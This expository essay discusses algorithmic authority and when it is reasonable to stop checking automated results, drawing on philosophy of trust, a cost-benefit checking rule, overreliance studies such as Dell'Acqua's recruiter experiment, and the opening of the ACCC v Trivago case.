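# Algorithmic authority and delegated responsibility: when people stop checking automated results

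## What it means to treat an algorithm as an authority

An algorithm is a fixed or learned procedure that a computer runs to turn inputs into a result such as a ranking, a route, a sum or an answer. People act on such results throughout the day, mostly without first checking them against independent evidence. A result has algorithmic authority when people believe it or act on it because an algorithm produced it, without any person vouching for it.

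In *We hold people with power to account. Why not algorithms?* (Guardian, 17 September 2018), the mathematician Hannah Fry called algorithms a "convenient source of authority" and "an easy way to delegate responsibility". In her everyday examples, hardly anybody routinely reads the second page of search results, visits every airline's site to test a price comparison, or checks a GPS route against a paper map. This is not foolish in itself, since checking takes time and the benefit may not justify it.

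In *Hello World*, Fry worries that people who habitually trust algorithms overlook the difference between one that is usually right and one whose quality nobody has established. A system's reliability is how often its results are right for a stated task under stated conditions. That reliability is known when the user, or someone the user can rightly depend on, has evidence of it, such as tests or a visible track record. When nobody has such evidence, people who follow a reliable system get right answers by a kind of luck, because they would have followed a bad system in the same way. Fry compares the market in algorithms to medicine before regulation, when a seller could bottle any coloured liquid and call it a cure-all. Her main example is a formula that Idaho used to set disabled residents' care budgets.

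In an interview, Science Friday's *the algorithms around us*, Fry points out that simple formulas have helped decide matters such as bail since the 1920s and 1930s. She thinks the newer developments are the amount of data behind them and the power people give them.

### An agreement among users

The phrase is older than Fry's essay. Nick Szabo, who writes on cryptography and contracts, used "algorithmic authorities" in *things as authorities* (2006) for devices such as unalterable audit trails and smart contracts, which would depend on secure protocols more than on trusted third parties. The better-known version comes from "A Speculative Post on the Idea of Algorithmic Authority" (2009) by Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet. In extracts in P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, Shirky defines it as the decision to treat as authoritative a process that nobody manages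 and that draws something useful out of many unreliable sources, "without any human standing beside the result saying 'Trust this because you trust me.'"

On Shirky's account, a tool becomes an authority gradually. At first it is only an information tool that combines material from many sources, with no manager signing off on the output. People come to trust it because it gives good results. Once they notice that others in their group trust it too, looking something up in Wikipedia, for example, counts within the group as answering the question. Shirky calls authority "a social agreement, not a culturally independent fact". It also comes in degrees, from settling a bet in a bar to supporting a claim in a dissertation defence, and in 2009 he placed most uses near the low end.

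Shirky's definition fits a search engine better than a satnav or a benefits formula, neither of which sifts through many unvetted sources. He admitted that its boundaries were unclear, since people trust spreadsheets too. But the part about no person vouching for the result applies to all of these systems.

A source that everyone accepts can still be wrong. Shirky himself gave the example of the credit-rating agencies, which were widely trusted and performed badly, and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale discusses this example in *Assessing Algorithmic Authority*. Pasquale accepts Shirky's description of algorithmic authority but worries about its effects. Google's ranking is a trade secret, and it changes so often that even a snapshot would give outsiders little chance of assessing its biases. Secret sorting may also let in prejudices that people once had to disguise with an explicit reason.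 Many questions, such as which news stories matter most today, have no accurate answer to compare a result with. Pasquale suspects that the top news results become important because a whole society looks at them. The tool may even shape the standard by which its users judge it. Someone who asks a personalised search engine what job to look for may find the results relevant partly because years of using the engine have shaped their idea of relevance.

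Pasquale's worries matter because Shirky's account needs users who can tell that the results are good. Users can do this when an algorithm settles a bar bet about a football score. When the procedure is secret and there is no answer to check the result against, a group has little to go on beyond its own habit, and it treats the fact that everyone uses the algorithm as a substitute for evidence of past accuracy. *things as authorities* had already proposed that algorithmic authorities should be open source. That would address the complaint about secrecy, but open code is not evidence of reliability, because a published formula can be wrong for years if nobody tests it.

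### When a result replaces one's own reasons

Whether it is ever reasonable to defer to an authority is a separate question from how authority arises. Most philosophers who now write on it start from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the difficulty as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that authorities serve people by mediating between them and the reasons that already apply to them.

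When two business partners take a quarrel to an arbitrator, the arbitrator weighs the considerations on both sides, and the ruling is supposed to reflect them. The partners then have to stop arguing from those considerations. A partner who treats the ruling as one more consideration to weigh has not really accepted arbitration. Raz calls the reason that such a ruling supplies pre-emptive because it replaces a person's own reasons on the question instead of being added to them. He considers an authority legitimate if people are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes this test in full.

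The usual case for letting a better judge replace one's own reasons is the track-record argument. In a made-up example, a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, its user would get 70 right alone, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 66 questions, 63 of them rightly, and disagree on 34, of which the system gets 27 right. A user who always follows the system ends with 90 right answers. If she instead backs her own judgement in half of the disagreements, with no special insight into which half, she ends with 80. She could beat 90 only if something marked out the 7 disagreements in which she is right, and much of the dispute about deference is about whether anything does.

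The argument also depends on knowing the system's track record. If a user scores 70 on her own and doesn't know whether the system scores 90 or 50, she can't know whether deferring to it would improve her results. The argument therefore supports Fry's distinction, since it justifies following a system only when its reliability is known.

Raz was concerned mainly with action. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, and *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates the two main theses. The first is that when an authority believes something, I have a reason to believe it that replaces my other relevant reasons rather than adding to them. The second is that this is justified by my own conscientious judgement that I am more likely to reach a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working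 the matter out myself. (In another version, the test is whether the belief would survive my later reflection.) Anne Baril, reviewing *Epistemic Authority*, notes that for Zagzebski even thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities in this sense. Fry's motorist therefore has a respectable defence, as long as she has conscientiously judged that the GPS finds routes better than she does. Baril doubts that the argument applies equally well to every subject. She thinks that some people may live better by working out their beliefs for themselves, particularly on moral and religious questions, where understanding one's reasons is part of what one wants. This concern does not apply to a thermometer, which people consult only for the temperature.

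McMyler raises a different problem. For Raz, people exercise authority through an act, typically an order, of a kind people use to give others pre-emptive reasons. On this view, telling people something can be an exercise of authority, but merely having a belief they find worth copying is not. A gardener who copies a neighbour's methods is not obeying the neighbour, who has told the gardener nothing. A thermometer reading is hardly an act of telling, and it is doubtful whether a hotel ranking is one. If McMyler is right, following an algorithm is closer to copying the neighbour's methods than to taking an expert's word. That bears on who answers for the outcome, because an expert who tells someone something has taken a position and can be asked to defend it, while the neighbour has promised nothing. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) tries to bring order to the continuing argument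 over Zagzebski's thesis, and asks what duties people might still owe to those who know better if the thesis fails.

### Lange's case for keeping one's own reasons

Lange (2025) applies this debate to AI systems in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He grants that some may qualify as artificial epistemic authorities because they outperform people in a particular domain. But he argues against what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons.

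Critics of Zagzebski had already pointed out that no authority considers everything, and that a layperson may have a reason the expert missed. Lange thinks AI makes this worse, because a system's impressive record encourages users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A second worry concerns people stuck in a community that has taught them to trust the wrong authorities. They have some chance of noticing a human authority's incoherence or bad arguments, but Lange says AI systems lack such failure markers because they show no hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning that a user can follow. (This is truer of an image classifier than of a chat assistant, which may print doubts and reasoning steps with its answer, though printed doubts help only if they appear where the errors are.) Finally, Lange objects that users who drop their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained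 verdict, as a doctor might, give up their reasons and receive none in exchange.

Lange proposes instead a total evidence view, in which the output counts as a contributory reason, heavy but still one among others. In practice the user defers by default to a system that has earned it, and withholds or revisits deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system;
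- evidence suggests that the system has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to pre-emption than the label suggests. Usually none of the four conditions holds, so the user defers and her own reasons play no part in the decision. Lange adds a set of exceptions, so much depends on whether users can recognize when one applies. That is hardest when a system makes few errors that users would notice in normal use without deliberately checking.

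An algorithm's authority can be limited to a particular domain if somebody has written down what that domain is. A tool for reading a certain kind of scan usually comes with such a statement. A general chat assistant takes questions about tax law and wild mushrooms in the same text box, and nothing on the screen shows which topics it was tested on.

Recurring errors count as evidence only once someone notices them. A traveller who books through a hotel ranking cannot tell from her stay whether the ranking left out a cheaper room. After fifty satisfactory stays, she still has no information about how often the ranking was right, but she may take those stays as evidence that it is reliable.

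Disagreement with another authority is a good warning, but someone has to get the second opinion, which is a form of checking. Users who never check will therefore miss the disagreement, and if they check every time, they are no longer deferring to the algorithm.

The last of the four, the user's own evidence, is the most promising for someone who cannot see how the system works. A driver who sees the tarmac end knows something that is probably not on the map. The satnav driver at the start of Fry's essay had such evidence and kept going, as one would expect from Lange's first objection. In the example above, the disagreements favoured the system 27 to 7, so a warning sign justifies overriding the system only if it appears nearly four times as often in disagreements where the system is wrong as in those where it is right. A road turning into a dirt track probably meets that threshold, but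 a vague feeling that an answer sounds off probably does not.

So a lone user who cannot see errors can apply Lange's conditions only in part. Lange partly concedes this when he writes that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, a mechanism for continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to tell when they should withhold deference. He says narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come closest. Requiring users to tell when to withhold deference is in tension with his claim that AI lacks failure markers, since they would have to notice what he says is hard to notice. The tension eases if institutions do most of the checking. A hospital can read the validation study, keep a log of errors and arrange second readings, so the conditions suit a hospital deciding whether to install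 a system much better than they suit a traveller with a phone.

Lange also hopes that his rule will keep experts in practice, because a doctor who must watch for exceptions has to keep using her medical judgment. The rule may have this effect if doctors do watch for exceptions.

### Trust that has stopped asking

People often don't check automated results, and C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust explains why. It starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between relying on something and trusting it. Suppose a lecturer notices a colleague passing the door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one morning, the lecturer is disappointed but has no complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, the lecturer could feel betrayed. The lecturer relied on the colleague in the first case and trusted the colleague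 in the second. For Baier, we can only rely on objects, not trust them, because an object such as a satnav has no goodwill to withdraw.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that there is another form of trust that people do direct at objects. This trust is an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. It combines a disposition to accept at once that the thing will work with a further disposition to turn away questions about that acceptance. Nguyen's most telling evidence is a car accident in which another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could no longer stop thinking about them.

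Strong evidence can overcome the attitude, but considerations that would have counted while the question was open are not enough to reopen it. A person can also hold the attitude despite general doubt. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who spends her career studying the failings of human memory, yet acts without hesitation on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Similarly, a person may sincerely say that chat assistants make things up, and then act on the next answer. If Nguyen is right, a general warning at the bottom of the screen may not change the attitude.

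Philosophers disagree about whether this is trust in the object itself. Sanford Goldberg has suggested that anger at a broken device is anger at the people who designed it. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope wants to know whether this rope will hold after all it has been through, and that the maker's intentions do not settle this. He adds that the builders of learned algorithms often do not understand what they have built. Nguyen's account seems to describe users' thinking better. But he expressly declines to claim that an object can deserve moral criticism, so Baier's point still holds for responsibility. A traveller may feel betrayed by a ranking, but only a person or a company can give her an explanation or a refund.

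Nguyen thinks that people need this attitude because their minds are limited. Nobody has the attention to re-examine each memory, instrument and informant before every act. Even one person's reasoning is often too long to hold in mind at once, so people rely on their earlier conclusions without keeping the evidence for them in mind. They have to treat other people's conclusions the same way, because there is now too much human knowledge for any one person to hold. The attitude also helps people act skilfully, since a climber who keeps worrying about the rope climbs badly.

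People who accept a conclusion in this way are exposed to its errors, because they let it directly shape what they think and do without having the reasons that support it. Nguyen says that when he uses Google, the order of the results steers his attention almost as if it were part of his own thinking. If the order is bad, he has no check against it, and the inertia that saved him effort delays his discovery of the problem.

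Nguyen separates what trust is from how someone came to trust, which connects his account to Fry's distinction. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has beginners fall on the rope again and again until they are bored, and only then do they stop thinking about it. Nguyen's toddler, who eats whatever his father hands him, trusts just as the climbers do, but without any grounds. Known reliability can explain how someone came to trust a system, but it doesn't change how the trust feels, so someone using an untested system can feel as secure as someone using a tested one.

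### The task, the check and the answer for it

"Delegating responsibility", in Fry's phrase, can mean handing over a task, ceasing to check it, or ceasing to answer for it. These are separate acts, though people often do them together. A bookkeeper who lets software add up the columns and then compares the total with the bank statement has handed over the task but still checks the result. A surgeon does not retest an instrument that the hospital's technicians have tested, but still answers to the patient for the operation. Conversely, an assistant may verify every figure in a report that only the director signs and answers for.

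The track-record argument is only about whether to check a system's answers. It shows that a user may be right more often if she stops weighing her own reasons against those of a better judge. A system that gets 90 out of 100 questions right still gets 10 wrong, and the argument does not address who bears the consequences of those errors.

In a post quoted in Pasquale's *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, Shirky says that it is much better to be wrong on good authority, because then "it's not your fault", and calls this the non-lawyer's version of due diligence. This is probably how friends and colleagues treat one another's mistakes, and reasonable reliance does lessen blame. But due diligence in the lawyer's sense requires an actual inquiry, and trusting a source because of its good reputation within one's circle doesn't involve one. The excuse also works best with people who trust the same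 source, and someone who loses money or care because of the result may never have agreed to trust it.

On McMyler's view of testimony, which Nguyen discusses, a hearer who accepts what a speaker says leaves the justification to the speaker, who has voluntarily taken responsibility for it. The kind of trust Nguyen describes does not require anyone to take on that responsibility. Someone crossing dangerous ground can step exactly where a stranger ahead steps, and the stranger may not know that anyone is behind. Following an algorithm is similar to following the stranger, unless a contract, warranty or law makes the operator responsible as a speaker would be.

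Delegated responsibility is best understood as handing over a task together with the care it requires. Whether liability and blame go with them is a separate question. The care can pass only to someone who takes it up. If the company that sells a system has not tested it, and the office that buys it assumes the company has, nobody is taking care, though each side may believe the other is.

The journalist Jamie Bartlett, writing in the Spectator, expected "It was the algorithm" to become a common excuse. He asked whether the blame should then fall on the programmer who wrote it years ago, the person who commissioned it, or the people who fed it data. Fry would ask algorithms the questions that the British politician Tony Benn used to ask powerful people, including "To whom are you accountable?" An algorithm cannot answer that question, so the people who built it, bought it or acted on its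 results have to.

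## When it is reasonable to stop checking

Checking takes time or money, and with a good system most checks find nothing wrong. A check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost. That average depends on how likely the result is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the error, and how much the user saves by catching it. Checking therefore pays when

cost of the check < (chance of error) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss avoided).

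Suppose a check costs £5, an error costs £100, and the check catches 90% of errors. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves 0.01 × 0.9 × £100 = £0.90 on average, so a user who checks everything loses £4.10 per result. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves £9 on average, so a user who never checks is £4 worse off per result than one who always does. Checking saves money only when the error rate is above about 5.6%. A user who knows both costs may still not know whether to check, because that depends on the error rate, which the result does not display.

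Finding an error does not always prevent all of the loss it would cause. Someone who discovers late at night that the suggested route is closed, for example, may have no other way home. A poor check can also overturn a correct result, and that risk counts against checking.

Who bears the loss also matters. Suppose checking a credit score takes £5 of a loan officer's time. If the score is wrong, she loses £10 and the applicant loses £100. At a 10% error rate, her check saves the applicant £9 on average but saves her only £0.90. She has no selfish reason to check, even though the check is worth more than it costs. Making her answer for the applicant's loss would give her one.

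### How long it takes to build a track record

A user can estimate a system's error rate directly by checking every result for a while and counting the errors. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that thirty results in a row are all correct is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Thirty clean checks in a row therefore just about rule out a 10% error rate, by the usual statistical standard of 5%. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 300. As a rule of thumb, after n clean checks in a row the error rate is probably below 3/n. A user with the costs above would need 53 clean checks, for a total of £265, to be confident that the error rate was below the break-even rate.

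A run of successful checks is weaker evidence of reliability if the checks can miss errors. If they catch 90% of errors, a system that is wrong 10% of the time will go through thirty checks without an error being found about 6% of the time. The checked tasks must also resemble the later ones. Thirty right answers about football are poor evidence that a system will be right about tax law, and if a provider replaces the model behind a chat assistant, some of the old record no longer applies.

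Higher stakes make the problem much worse. If an error costs £10,000 instead of £100, the break-even error rate falls to about 1 in 1,800, and a user would need about 5,400 checks that found no errors to show that the system's error rate was lower. Hardly any individual could do this many, but a hospital, a regulator or a large group of customers who pooled their results could.

Ordinary use provides some evidence of reliability when errors are visible without a deliberate check. If one error in ten is visible, 300 uses with no visible errors provide about as much evidence as 30 deliberate checks that find none. But the user has to know what share of errors is visible, and for something like a hotel ranking, that share may be close to zero.

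### Two systems with the same expected error rate

Suppose tests have shown that one system is wrong 5.5% of the time. A second system is untested, and as far as anyone can tell, its error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which also averages 5.5%. Fry's distinction between known and unknown reliability implies that users should treat the two systems differently, but the reason is not obvious.

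For a single use, checking either system's result costs £5 and saves £4.95 on average, so the user should accept both results unchecked. Uncertainty about the error rate doesn't change this, because the expected saving depends only on the average error rate.

This changes if she will use the system many times. She has nothing more to learn about the tested system's average error rate. But if she learns that the untested system is the 10% kind, she can check everything and gain £4 per use, and if it is the 1% kind, she can stop checking. Knowing which kind it is would be worth £2 per use on average. Thirty checks cost £150 and save £148.50 on average, so the net cost of finding out is about £1.50. If all thirty are clean, the chance that the system is the 10% kind falls from 50% to about 7%. So the untested system deserves more checking than the tested one at the start, and may deserve less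 later.

The uncertainty also matters to anyone who has to deal with many users' errors at once. If 10,000 people each use the tested system once, they can expect about 550 wrong results. The rival would produce either about 100 or about 1,000. An individual user has no reason to mind this uncertainty, but an appeals office might be able to handle 550 complaints but not 1,000. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that when many organisations buy the same system, its weaknesses can cause them all to fail at once. Their examples include a market crash that starts when several trading systems misread the same input. Tested systems can also fail this way, but testing gives somebody a chance to find the shared fault before everyone depends on the system.

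The operator of an automated system may be able to change its error rate, and may save money by letting it rise. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator who can learn a firm's quality only through costly inspections, while the firm benefits from a reputation for quality. In their model, inspections inform the regulator and also give the firm an incentive to maintain quality. Similarly, a hotel site that earns commission has less reason to rank hotels honestly if it knows that no customer will compare prices. A check that finds nothing may therefore still have been worthwhile, because the prospect of it kept the operator careful. Each customer would prefer that somebody else do the checking, which is a good reason to give the job to a regulator.

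### What people stop learning when they stop checking

Someone who never checks loses the evidence she would need to decide whether to start again. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, August 2026) simulates this problem with 400 users who each face 100 tasks in turn. On each task, a user can work alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the AI and verify its answer.

The agents roughly follow the checking rule. The gain from catching a wrong answer is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the agent notices, times the chance that the agent can solve the task alone. Verifying can also improve a partly correct answer. The agent weighs these gains against the effort of verifying and usually picks the option that looks best.

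The agents don't know how good the AI is, so each keeps a tally of how often the AI's answers have been correct, partly correct or wrong. An agent who verifies an answer learns which of these it was and adds it to the tally with full weight. If the agent accepts the answer without verifying it, the entry gets less weight and is biased towards optimism, so a wrong answer may be recorded as partly correct. Biswas caps the total weight of the tally so that new results can always change an agent's belief.

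When the AI was poor, agents who saw its quality by verifying its answers ended with an average trust of 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.534 for those who did not. The gap is in the expected direction but small, and it largely follows from the assumption that unverified answers look better than they are.

Copying had a much larger effect. In some runs, Biswas made accepting unverified answers more attractive when an agent's neighbours were doing it. On hard tasks with a poor AI, agents verified answers on 29% of tasks without this social pull and on 0.2% at its maximum. Overreliance, which Biswas measures as unverified use weighted by how wrong the answers were, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. When agents learned from each other's experiences without this pull, their levels of trust became more alike, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. These results fit Shirky's account of how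 a group comes to accept an authority, and suggest that the group may also stop producing the evidence that could correct it.

A simplified equation in the paper allows a group to stop verifying suddenly and not resume when conditions improve. The full simulation showed a smooth decline in verification instead. Biswas therefore expects real groups to become overreliant gradually, which would make the change harder to notice.

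Biswas then tried three remedies at a moderate level of social pull, where agents were verifying only 4% of the time:

- showing agents when their neighbours verified, which raised verification to 100%;
- weakening the pull of other agents' unverified use, which raised it to 17%;
- making verification much cheaper, which raised it to 12%.

Biswas set the pull of visible verification at more than three times the strength of the harmful pull it had to overcome, and reports that weaker settings brought only a partial recovery. The numbers come from chosen parameters, not observations of people, and the AI's quality never changes during a run. The simulation therefore doesn't show that visibility generally outweighs convenience. It is best read as an account of how a group could stop checking without anyone becoming lazier or the AI becoming worse.

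According to the paper, a user can also score as overreliant without doing anything wrong. Suppose an AI is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%, and that accepting its answers unverified is the best available policy. A user who follows that policy will still accept some bad answers and score 0.15 on the overreliance measure. Accepting one error therefore does not show that the user was wrong to skip the check.

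People who stop checking may also get worse at it. Ibrahim and colleagues think that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They are more worried about language models, which are less reliable and are used for reasoning and judgement in general. In the example at the start, if lack of practice cuts a user's catch rate from 90% to 40%, a check on the 10% system saves only £4, which is less than it costs. It is then reasonable for her not to check, but only because she lost the skill by not checking earlier.

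### Recruiters with better and worse advice

The management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when they get better advice. He starts from a model in which a recruiter can either follow a machine's recommendation or put in a fixed amount of effort to be certain of the right answer. She makes the effort only when the probability that the machine is wrong exceeds the effort required. This is the checking rule with a catch rate of 100% and a loss of 1.

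The model implies that a better machine can lead to worse decisions. If effort costs 0.10 and the machine is wrong 11% of the time, the recruiter always makes the effort and every decision is right. If the error rate falls to 9%, she stops, and 9% of the decisions are wrong. Stopping is reasonable for her because her payoff, net of effort, rises from 0.90 to 0.91. Her employer may still be worse off if it cares about the decisions and does not bear the cost of her effort.

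Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each and decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes maths scores, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each of them no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or a "perfect" one that always gave the right answer, and told them how accurate their AI was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not on the other 32. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

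The table adds his estimated effects to the average of the group without AI.

| AI accuracy | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, by about eleven seconds, though they did not click on significantly more information. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so it would be as accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder as that the better one made them less attentive.

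The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The two groups' accuracy on right-or-wrong decisions differed by one percentage point, well within chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account. On this scale, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The HBS AI Institute's 2026 summary, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the difference in accuracy.

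Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Recruiters given the 85% accurate AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but they managed only 74%. Their interventions introduced about eleven more errors per hundred recommendations than they fixed. He argues that they were too alert for a task like this. Collins also points out that one group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so nobody can tell whether the accuracy figure or the wording changed people's behaviour. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

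As Collins's point shows, the simple checking rule wrongly assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The recruiters had little independent evidence, only a short application and their own judgement, which was right 72% of the time without help. As the track-record argument implies, overruling a more accurate system on that basis tends to make results worse. Employers who want people to oversee a good system need to give them information that the system lacks.

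### How rarely is too rarely

The title of Dell'Acqua's paper implies blame, and so does "complacency", the usual word in aviation and process control for insufficient monitoring of automation. Neville Moray, who studied how operators watch instruments, objected to the word. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all constantly, so even one who divides her attention optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. In Moray's view, an operator who rarely checks an instrument is to blame only if she checks it less often than is optimal.

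The rule at the start of this section doesn't give such a rate, because with a fixed error rate one should check either everything or nothing. Intermediate rates make sense when the error rate may change. Suppose a user checks every tenth result from the system that is wrong 1% of the time. After allowing for the errors she catches, this costs her about 41p per use, or £410 over 1,000 uses. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, a user who never checks will lose about £4,000 more over 1,000 uses than one who checks everything. The spot-checker will catch her first error after about 110 uses on average, and can then check every result. Her spot checks are worth their cost if the chance of such a change is more than about one in ten.

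While the system works normally, this user misses 91% of its errors. A manager who looked only at the missed errors would call her careless, although she is checking at a sensible rate. To show that she was complacent, the manager would have to work out what rate of checking the costs and risks justified and find that she checked less often than that.

Researchers have tried to do this for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks, one of them automated. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and compares earlier participants with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty, so the charge of poor monitoring had some basis. The best strategy in this model was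 the same however reliable the automation was, which the simple rule would not lead one to expect. That result presumably depends on the penalties the model gives to glances and missed failures, and optimal rates have to be worked out from the details of a task.

Workload also affects how much checking is reasonable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Each check a busy operator makes leaves another task unwatched, so it may be reasonable for her to check less often. If her employer gave her too many tasks, the employer is at least as responsible as she is for the errors she misses.

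### Evidence without understanding

Most users cannot follow how a modern algorithm reaches its results. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for whether its result is justified. For many computations, no human could go through all the steps. If justified belief required going through them, hardly anyone could justifiably believe a weather forecast.

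Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that evidence of a process's reliability is enough to justify trusting its results. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's illustration, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good one tomorrow more likely, whereas a good espresso from a bad machine is just luck. Durán and Formanek first applied the theory to computer simulations. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies it to algorithms in general, as an alternative to requiring that their inner workings be visible.

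Goldman's original theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable, so a person who follows an untested system that happens to be good would be justified. This is the lucky user who worries Fry. Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by requiring researchers to give reasons for thinking a method reliable. They name four sources of such reasons: tests of whether the program does its mathematics correctly and matches the real world; agreement among differently built models; a history of successes and failures; and expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself. The tests and methods also need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

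Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) set a different condition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, where they distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If someone trusts a good system because of its attractive interface, her trust fits the system's quality but isn't warranted. One way to test for warrant is to ask whether trust would fall if the system got worse, and hers would not as long as the interface stayed the same.

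Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trusting a system to be correct means being able to tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong, not just knowing its average accuracy. They imagine a system that is right only half the time, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal. A user who knows the pattern can rely on the system for some cases and not for others. Suppose a system is wrong 5.5% of the time overall, but 1% of the time on familiar questions and 10% on unusual ones, with equal numbers of each. Under the checking rule, a user who knows only the average should never check. A user who can recognise the unusual questions should check those, and gains £2 per use on average, as does the user in the earlier example who learns which kind of system she has.

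The two positions are closer than they first appear. Neither requires a user to understand the algorithm, since good tests can make trust respond to a system's real quality. They differ when a system changes after it has been tested. If a company tests a system properly, publishes the result and then changes the system, customers who still rely on the old test will trust the system however bad it becomes. Their trust is no longer warranted in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues. Durán and Formanek could reply that the old test was never evidence about the new system, but then their theory also requires someone to keep the evidence up to date. For a user who has stopped checking, having current evidence is more important than understanding the algorithm.

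Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that the reliability that matters here belongs to the user and the system together. When a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious, so the same output leads the engineer to reliable beliefs and the novice to unreliable ones. The paper also discusses a police officer using a rescue robot's radiation map that accounts only for radiation from solid objects. If the officer doesn't know about that limit, relying on the map in a contaminated laboratory can put people in danger, even if the system scored well in tests.

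Schmidt and Blatt also argue that systems should be more reliable when the moral stakes are higher, as the break-even error rate in the checking rule implies. Since most users cannot collect the evidence needed to establish reliability when the stakes are high, they want independent certifiers to do it. A certifier would need access to what they call a construction model, which lists the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and the steps they have taken against them. It would also have to examine how users are trained. A user who relies on such a certificate has a good reason to stop checking within the limits it states, and the certifier has taken on part of the responsibility for the result.

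## Hotel price comparison: the Trivago case

When a hotel comparison site makes a mistake, the user usually loses only money, so it is possible to work out whether checking would have been worthwhile. The user relies on the site to find offers, match prices for the same kind of room, and rank the results. She could do this herself by visiting booking sites one at a time, but the service is meant to save her the work.

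Trivago, a company based in Germany, runs a site of this kind. It promised Australian television viewers "the ideal hotel for the best price" without "searching for hours", and said it would show all the prices for the exact same room. In August 2018 Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Trivago for misleading consumers. Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against the company in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), which covers 1 December 2016 to 13 September 2019. His findings show that the site fell short at all three tasks.

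### How an offer reached the top

For each hotel, Trivago showed one offer in large green type, with white space around it and a green "View Deal" button below. The court called this the Top Position Offer. Three other offers appeared to its left in smaller type, and a "More Deals" button opened a list of more. Clicking an offer took the user to the booking site that had made it, and that site owed Trivago a cost-per-click fee whether or not the user booked. These fees were Trivago's main income, since it didn't charge users, and each booking site decided how much to bid.

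Trivago did not display an offer if the fee was below a minimum it set. As a result, in at least some cases the cheapest offer for a room never appeared on the site, and users could not have found it by reading the page more carefully.

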